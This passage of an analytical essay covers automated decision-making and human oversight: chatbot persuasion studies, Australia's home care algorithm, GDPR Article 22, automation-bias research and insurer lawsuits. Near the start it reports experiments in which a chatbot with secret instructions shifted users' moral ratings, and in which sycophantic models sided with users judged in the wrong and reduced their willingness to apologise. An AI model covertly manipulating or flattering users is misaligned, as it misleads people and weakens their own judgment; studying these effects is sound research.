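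In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary cases, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. They asked 53 young people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. A chatbot with secret instructions to change their minds then discussed some of the cases with them. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Ratings did not change significantly for cases discussed with a neutral chatbot.

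The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer was small and inconsistent. The design also has a problem, because the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out, but their control cases are a weak check because their ratings started near the middle.

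Commercial chatbots can affect moral judgment by agreeing with the user too readily, even without secret instructions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves as about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. In an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants,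 Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that even one such conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

The flattering model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. This could encourage thoughtlessness in Arendt's sense. But the study measured what people said they would do about fairly minor conflicts, not whether they went on to apologise.

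Advice can also depend on how someone presents the case. In tests of four models, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial changes to a story had little effect on the verdict. Telling it from another point of view changed the verdict much more often. Changing how the model had to answer, such as requiring the verdict before the explanation, had the largest effect. Two officials could therefore get opposite advice about the same family if their offices used different forms.

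Other experiments suggest that people resist such advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) showed 642 people dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column. Participants who had seen no advice favoured a human expert over an AI in 72.6 per cent of choices. The figure was 53.2 per cent among those who read labelled advice from both the columnist and GPT-4, and 46.3 per cent when the researchers hid the sources. Much of the resistance therefore seems to be to the idea of machine advice more than to its content. The comparison is inexact because the first group said whose advice they would like to receive, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful.

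The military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, resisted for longer. Some changed their minds after hearing a robot's moral advice, but most of them soon returned to their original view that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. One complained that the advice "lacks the human element of honor and empathy." The cadets had a professional code to rely on, and the study gave them another chance to reconsider. An official who approves a recommendation and moves on to the next file may never get that chance. None of the participants in these experiments were judges deciding real cases, who may have different reasons to follow or ignore a machine.

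### Blame after following a machine

If people could escape blame by following a machine, they would have a reason to defer to it even when they disagreed. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested whether people are punished less when they follow advice. Decision-makers could either keep 100 points, which were worth real money, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, recommending one of the options. Then 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish each kind of choice, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

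Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing people who had chosen selfishly without advice. They spent about a fifth less on people who had followed selfish advice, whether it came from a human (4.35 points) or an AI (4.33 points). However, they held people more responsible for a selfish choice if those people had followed the AI's advice rather than a human's. Punishment rose to 6.12 points for people who had chosen selfishly against advice to be generous.

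People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a theoretical article, warns that users may excuse harmful results by saying that "the system decided". But Leib and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which people felt they shared responsibility with their adviser to the same degree whether it was a human or an AI. They also cite research in which experienced managers preferred human advice to an algorithm's when they wanted to share responsibility for a decision. These findings count against the idea that people turn to machines mainly to escape blame, although a manager who wants to spread blame among colleagues may have different motives from a minister who wants to avoid public questions.

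In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that people strongly blamed both the developers and the users of a system that had caused harm. A simple explanation of the system's decision did not change how much they blamed anyone. But if the explanation revealed that the decision depended on race or gender, they blamed the developers and users more, though not the machine. In medicine, according to research summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of AI in surgery, mock jurors do not judge doctors more harshly for following an AI's advice when it matches standard care, and people blame the institution more after an error that involved AI.

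## Australia's home care algorithm that assessors cannot override

Since November 2025, Australia has used an algorithm to set how much government-funded care each older person assessed for help at home receives. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong has no legal power to change it, whereas the participants in those experiments were free to ignore a machine's advice.

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services that help people stay out of nursing homes. At the end of June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

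### From an interview to a budget

An assessor visits or telephones the older person and works through the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), assessors can enter the answers in an online portal, in an app or on paper for uploading later. From these answers, one algorithm places the person in one of eight funding levels and another sets a priority, which affects how long the person waits. The assessor still helps to prepare the support plan and approves some services, but only within the limits of the computer's result (SocialMag, 2026).

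HelloCare (2025) reports that the health department insists the algorithm is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence. The moral judgment therefore lies in the rules, which determine, for instance, how much weight difficulty walking gets compared with memory loss.

According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, designers should find such rules by assessing many people, recording what care they needed, and then checking whether people who received that care did well. There is no public evidence that anyone did this for Support at Home. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. The questionnaire also combines 11 existing tests, each with its own error rate. The article warns that these errors compound, but errors in opposite directions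 can also cancel out. Only a study of actual outcomes would show which happens here.

Funding ranges from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. Neighbouring levels differ by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, or roughly A$100 to A$385 a week. If an hour of help costs A$100, a person placed one level too low loses between one and four hours of help a week. Someone who should be on level 2 but is placed on level 1 loses about a third of their proper budget.

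The department had planned to let assessors correct such mistakes. Its May 2025 guide told assessors they could accept or adjust the tool's results, and the software had buttons for doing so, but the department withdrew this power before the launch. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that later questioning in the Senate revealed that officials had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override, and had never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, described her "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

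### The case for consistency

The government barred overrides for consistency. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department describes standardisation as a way to share limited aged care funding consistently and equitably.

The argument against letting assessors override the algorithm is serious. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and they work for a range of organisations, which share five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the ANAO, the national audit office. If every assessor could change the result, two people with the same needs might receive different budgets because one had a more generous assessor or a more persuasive relative, and those least able to argue would do worst. An increase for one person also uses money that could have gone to someone further down the queue,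 whom the assessor never meets and has little reason to consider. A fixed rule avoids these problems, and if it is wrong, officials can correct it for everyone at once.

The algorithm guarantees the same result for the same answers, but not equal treatment of equal needs. Suppose two women both need help with washing and can walk only short distances. One has arthritis that has been stable for years, and the other has motor neurone disease and will probably be unable to stand within months. If the rules give too little weight to the speed of the second woman's decline, they will treat her badly however consistently they are applied. In practice, Liao reports, the tool repeatedly failed to identify urgency in people who were deteriorating rapidly. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease.

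Assessors still have to use judgment when they cannot override the algorithm. For example, they must decide whether a man who can dress himself on good days "needs help with dressing". Assessors may answer differently, so some inconsistency remains, and it is harder to spot in their answers than in an override. An assessor who fears that a client will get too little support may also be tempted to exaggerate the client's frailty.

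Aristotle wrote in book 5, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a law has to be general, so it will not fit some cases. Equity corrects the law in those cases by supplying the decision the lawmaker would have made had he been present. It does not let officials decide however they like. The department could let assessors depart from the algorithm's result if they gave written reasons, and could audit those who did so unusually often or generously. This would keep most of the gain in consistency, because the algorithm would still settle ordinary cases.

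The critics' case for an override depends on assessors' judgment, however, and some assessors may be unqualified. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. An unqualified assessor might well do worse than the algorithm. That is a reason to check qualifications before restoring the override, but it hardly justifies denying the override to qualified nurses.

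### Complaints and reviews

One family told Anderson that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite her considerable needs. The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes someone with a brain tumour who depends on physiotherapy to keep walking. This person was on level 3 of 4 under the old system, and a reassessment put them on level 3 of 8. Their partner, who started the petition, writes that they can't afford to make up the difference and that the physiotherapy will have to stop. These are the families' own accounts, and they don't establish how common such cases are.

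From November 2025 to early June 2026, people asked the department to review 989 decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The department had finalised 606 of the requests. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and 102 had no legal standing. Of the 224 decisions that Liao reports as either upheld or altered, the department altered about 59 per cent.

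That rate is high, but it doesn't show that 59 per cent of all decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to ask for a review when they have a strong case. Some of the changes may also have corrected an assessor's answers rather than a fault in the rules. The small number of requests, 989 against 200,000 assessments a year, is weak evidence that everyone else got the right level. Applicants often do not know how the tool arrived at their result, and an ill person of 85 may not want to fight a government department.

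### The Ombudsman's findings

Anderson began investigating in April 2026. According to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026), critics immediately objected that he was examining complaints about the tool rather than the algorithm itself. MND Australia, the charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that such an inquiry could miss the central issue.

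Anderson published his report on 26 October and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, partly because the public had no adequate explanation of how answers became results. He called the tool a "technological black box". The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to give people subject to automated decisions a way to seek review and an explanation in plain language, and to have the government publish the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

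The department defended its preparation by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and the assessments of 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the classification algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The live trial ran from April to July 2023, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) live trial*. That was more than two years before the current rules took effect, which supports Anderson's point. A trial of the questions can show that assessors understand them and that the answers are reliable, but not that later rules turn those answers into the right budget.

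His harshest criticism, quoted in Orange City Life, was that the department "did not, and may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. He also challenged the government's main argument, saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that the officials who decide on assessments could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. Anderson also recommended having independent experts evaluate the tool clinically, reviewing the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, better explaining how people can challenge a decision, and strengthening audits.

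The department merely "noted" the recommendation on overrides. It pointed to an escalation pathway, announced in July, that lets assessors refer complex cases to the department. Assessors can then correct the answers they entered, but the algorithm still sets the budget. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway "a sensible approach" but asked for more. A central team could be more consistent than thousands of separate assessors, though Anderson doubted that the pathway was enough. The ministers responsible conceded that the system "isn't always getting it right". The government expects to open a further review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and has promised an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year.

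A Senate committee went further in November 2026 and called for an immediate law change to let clinicians override the algorithms. The opposition had already introduced a bill to do this. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

### How many people received too little

Nobody knows how many people the algorithm has under-assessed. Anderson's report is evidence about how the department ran the system, but he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The Senate committee heard that under-assessment was frequent, but only from witnesses' accounts. The number of people who received too much is also unknown, and few of them will have complained.

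Researchers could test the algorithm by taking a random sample of applicants and having experienced clinicians decide how much care each person needed, without seeing the algorithm's results. If the clinicians usually assigned more care than the algorithm did, its rules would probably be too strict. If the clinicians disagreed with one another as much as with the algorithm, the government's case for consistency would be much stronger.

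When the department removed the override, it gave up an easier way to find faults in the algorithm. The software could have recorded each override as a disagreement between a trained assessor and the rules. A cluster of these records about motor neurone disease might have exposed that fault within weeks. Instead, patients had to discover it and campaign about it.

Deaths on the waiting list are a poor measure of the algorithm's errors. More than 6,400 people died while waiting for their funding, but some very old and ill people would die during any wait, and long waits also result from shortages of money and staff. A better measure would be the number of people who died waiting because the tool had given them too low a priority.

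Even so, the case probably meets the first condition. The motor neurone pathway comes close to an admission that the tool had failed some people in urgent need, and one clear case is enough to meet the condition. The process was also unfair regardless of the error rate, because nobody could properly explain to applicants the decisions about their care, and the person who had examined them could not correct those decisions. Applicants who happened to get the right level had this complaint too, though a much smaller one.

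### When the law said "may"

Unlike the home care rules, which gave officials no discretion, the law behind Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework was changed to allow it, but the software kept working as though it had not been. The framework sets penalties for unemployed people who fail to meet conditions such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The law used to say that officials "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if the person had repeatedly failed to comply and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. For example, a job seeker might miss a morning appointment but turn up later the same day.

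Nobody changed the computer system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official decided whether there was a reasonable excuse and recorded the answer. If the answer was no and the penalty due was cancellation, the system cancelled the payment automatically. Officials never considered the additional question, and the software gave them no point at which to do so.

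Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled this way. The payment was already below the poverty line. Another 45 people lost theirs automatically after the employment department had paused such cancellations, bringing the total to the 1,009 reported by Information Age. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642, almost certainly because the footnote mark 2 directly after "964" in the Ombudsman's text was mistaken for a digit. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, estimates that about 310,000 people had welfare payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024, according to The Point. That estimate covers a longer period and far more than the one type of cancellation examined in Anderson's report.

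The error began when the employment department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the computer cancelled payments, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia, which makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to discuss. The department replied that the bill was meant to support existing practice, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The policy staff and lawyers resemble the designer and caseworkers in the earlier example, although they were less careful.

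The department had less excuse after outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023. Draft legal advice in March 2024 made the problem fairly certain, but the department did not pause the cancellations until July. Anderson wrote that it appeared to have chosen "to pass the risk" to job seekers instead of bearing it. The department had moved from negligence to recklessness, although the software worked the same way throughout.

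### Fault among those who write the rules

A home care assessor who sees that a result is wrong, and says so, has judged the case for herself, so she is neither deferring to the algorithm nor thoughtless in Arendt's sense. Resigning, as Arendt might have urged, would not help the client, because another assessor who entered the same answers would get the same result. It is hard to blame her for anything unless she recorded the answers carelessly.

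The question is therefore whether the officials and ministers who wrote the rules and withdrew the override are at fault. They never meet the applicants, but they know that any rule applied to hundreds of thousands of people will misjudge some of them. That knowledge alone does not make them guilty, because human assessors would misjudge some people as well. But they do have to justify preventing a trained assessor from correcting an error she can see.

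Consistency is an honest reason for doing so, and nothing in Anderson's reported findings suggests that anyone wanted older people to suffer. The chair of the Senate committee, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens, accuses the system of rationing care. Every limited budget requires rationing, so rationing alone is not malicious. It would be malicious if officials had deliberately set the levels below what they knew people needed to save money. There is no evidence of that. An opposing MP said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which the aged care minister, Sam Rae, attributed to a shortage of provider capacity. If money was going unspent, though, the argument that one person's increase comes at another's expense is weaker.

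The rule-writers were at least negligent before the launch. They dropped a safeguard that their own guidance had promised, against expert advice and without testing the final rules. According to the petition, emails released under freedom of information law show that the department warned Rae three days before the launch that assessors would be unable to override the tool. If so, he knew that the safeguard was missing, but not necessarily that the results would be wrong. By June 2026 the government knew that the tool could miss urgent need in one disease. It knowingly took a risk with the care of people with other fast-moving illnesses when it kept the ban on overrides for them without first finding out whether the tool failed them too.

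The home care algorithm's decisions are harder to challenge in court than Robodebt's were, because the algorithm is part of the legal rules. Robodebt's claimants could point to an Act of Parliament that the averaging program had broken, but a home care decision can be lawful and still give a person far less help than she needs.

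## Laws that require a human to review the decision

Assessors in Australia cannot override the home care algorithm. The Ombudsman proposed the remedy lawmakers usually choose, which is to put a person back into the decision. This restores the judgment the agency had delegated if the reviewer studies the file. A reviewer who approves the result without reading it is only deferring to the algorithm, and can make an injustice harder to challenge because a person has now signed the decision.

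### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as by refusing them a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

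An organisation can try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve each result and claiming that a human decided. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had cut off drivers its software suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in the decisions hardly more than symbolic.

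When a decision involves two companies, neither may be held responsible for it. The dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023, began when a lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

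The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the refusal counted as a decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the ruling was the Court's first interpretation of the article. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

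After SCHUFA, the legal status of a score depends on how far other people defer to it, which is difficult to measure. If a bank follows the score in 95 per cent of cases, its loan officers may be following it without thinking, or they may be thinking carefully and usually agreeing with an accurate score. To tell which, an investigator would have to look at what the officers do when the score is wrong.

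### Newer laws and bills

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers the design of AI systems as well as their use. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants or determine access to public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 names explicitly. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to examine every decision.

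These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with looser rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions without human involvement, although stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The Act does tighten the definition of a solely automated decision, which now covers any decision made without "meaningful" human involvement. But for most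 decisions, the law requires human review only afterwards, and only if the person asks. In Robodebt's pilots, about 40 per cent of people responded to the government's letter, so a right that people have to claim may not help most of them.

California's legislature approved the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) in 2026. The bill would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). If a system only assisted with such a decision, a person would have to verify its output. McNerney's broader 2025 bill also covered hiring and promotion, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (HR Dive).

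The narrower bill passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10. In September 2026 it was awaiting Newsom's decision, and it would apply from 1 July 2027 if he signed it, according to the California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

In Australia, the MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill on automated decisions by the federal government on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as a way to prevent another Robodebt, since the royal commission recommended such a law in 2023. Under the bill, agencies would have to tell people when they had used automation, and officials could override the computer. It is a private member's bill, and Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) concedes that the government is unlikely to support it.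 The government has instead asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, as iTnews reports in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Under a more modest duty that starts on 10 December 2026, companies must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their computer programs make, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

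### What reviewers do with a wrong answer

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with instruments that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that occasionally failed. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid wrongly prompted an action, students using it took that action about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments showed that the prompt was wrong.

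Experience helps reviewers catch an automated system's mistakes, but not enough to make their review reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
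|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced specialists, doing the work they had trained for, were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

Training people to use AI does not solve the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice on each. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with errors in three. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent. The AI Act's aim that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias therefore looks optimistic, although the trial was small and used written cases rather than patients.

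Officials deciding about people may behave differently. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people defer to algorithms. Participants made a decision about a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm was no more persuasive than the expert. This does not prove that participants judged independently, because they could have trusted both too much.

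The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

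A reviewer who behaves this way can make a system discriminatory even if the system makes the same number of mistakes about each group. Suppose a program wrongly recommends dismissing 100 majority teachers and 100 minority teachers. If reviewers reject 40 of the mistakes about the majority but only 20 about the minority, 60 majority teachers and 80 minority teachers lose their jobs. Each reviewer may sincerely believe, with some justification, that they used their own judgment.

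In a third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no special deference to the algorithm, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They ran the experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggest that it had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but untested, and civil servants might also have resisted the stereotype before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from the earlier experiment on the general public, not from the kind of officials who review decisions under these laws.

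*'Just like I thought'* reports a similar finding among professionals. Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers could catch a faulty recommendation that struck them as odd, but they would also reject a fair one that went against a prejudice.

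In a study of human oversight published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that a reviewer's instructions matter as much as their attentiveness.

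People can also follow strongly biased advice against their own inclinations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates of different races. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90 per cent of the time, whichever group it favoured. Stereotypes alone cannot explain this, so deference and selective adherence probably both occur, depending on the task and on how strong the advice is.

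### Cigna: an alleged 1.2 seconds per claim

Unlike the participants in these experiments, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna allegedly refused claims without looking at the cases, and the company faces a lawsuit over it. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks whether the treatment on a bill matches a diagnosis for which Cigna has agreed to pay. If it does not, a Cigna doctor can refuse the claim as medically unnecessary. The list of matching diagnoses therefore largely determines what a patient is judged to be owed.

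ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports a further allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. A real review of five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 people working full time for the two months, and would have used up much of what the system saved.

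Cigna rejects this account. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company calls ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how and when it uses PxDx. Cigna has also said that the system speeds up payment for routine tests and treatments, and that it denies nobody care because the check takes place after patients have received them. An unexpected bill can still harm a patient, but less than if a doctor had called off the treatment.

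In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, by the patients' own account, doctors were using the algorithm. The judge replied that no reasonable reading of the plans allowed an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He therefore let the patients proceed with their claim that Cigna had breached its duties to them.

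Other parts of the ruling favoured Cigna. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer testified that PxDx had not processed their bills and they offered no contrary evidence. At this stage a judge assumes that most of the allegations are true, so the 1.2-second figure has not been proven in court. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that its decisions had broken the law on employee benefits. In August 2026 the two sides were still asking for more time, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

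If the allegations are true, the doctors were at least reckless, since they must have known that some mismatches come from coding errors or unusual patients. That doesn't mean they wanted anyone to pay a bill wrongly. The case would involve malice if Cigna knowingly refused valid claims to keep the money, but the lawsuit has not yet established even that any of the refused claims were valid.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

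A second lawsuit concerns how long elderly patients may stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the federal insurance programme for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need such care by comparing them with earlier patients. The families who sued in November 2023 say UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment and overrode patients' own doctors.

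The first named patient, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he was receiving physical therapy that July, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. It denies wrongdoing. It mainly argues that the case rests on a "faulty premise", because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth has described the tool as a guide that helps carers plan what a patient will need, and says its medical directors decide coverage.

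Whether those directors really decided depends partly on how free they were to disagree. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm predicted. If so, employees could lawfully reach a different conclusion but had a strong reason not to. The complaint also alleges that patients win more than 90 per cent of their appeals, yet only about 0.2 per cent of them appeal. As with the home care reviews, the success rate of appeals does not give the overall error rate. The small number of appeals is more worrying, because a right of appeal that few patients use can leave nearly every mistaken refusal in place.

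In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but he let the families sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. These documents could settle whether reviewers were under pressure. The company does not have to reveal the tool's source code or data.

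The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the families' account, but the company started using naviHealth's services and the tool together, so the increase does not show the tool's separate effect. The court postponed the dispute over whether nH Predict makes decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 October 2026 to name their expert witnesses. The filings that Georgetown Law lists up to 18 September include no ruling on the merits or on whether other patients may join as a class.

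### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. His argument runs as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people usually cannot do this reliably, and that explanations and training do not make up for it.
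3. The presence of a human nevertheless reassures the public and the courts, so agencies can adopt flawed or unsuitable systems without having to justify them.
4. When something goes wrong, blame falls on the reviewer, in what other writers call a "moral crumple zone", and not on those who chose the system.

Green concludes that the burden of proof should shift to agencies. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for this kind of decision. If it relies on human oversight, it should also produce evidence that the oversight works. The public should then be able to review the proposal and reject it.

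The experiments on wrong advice support his second step fairly well. The third is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have dropped if they had no human reviewer to point to. Still, organisations do defend their systems by pointing to the people involved. UnitedHealth's defence is that its doctors decide, and the Dutch finance ministry insisted that staff, not the risk model, had decided every family's entitlement. Both statements could be true even if the doctors and staff exercised little judgment.

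### When review works

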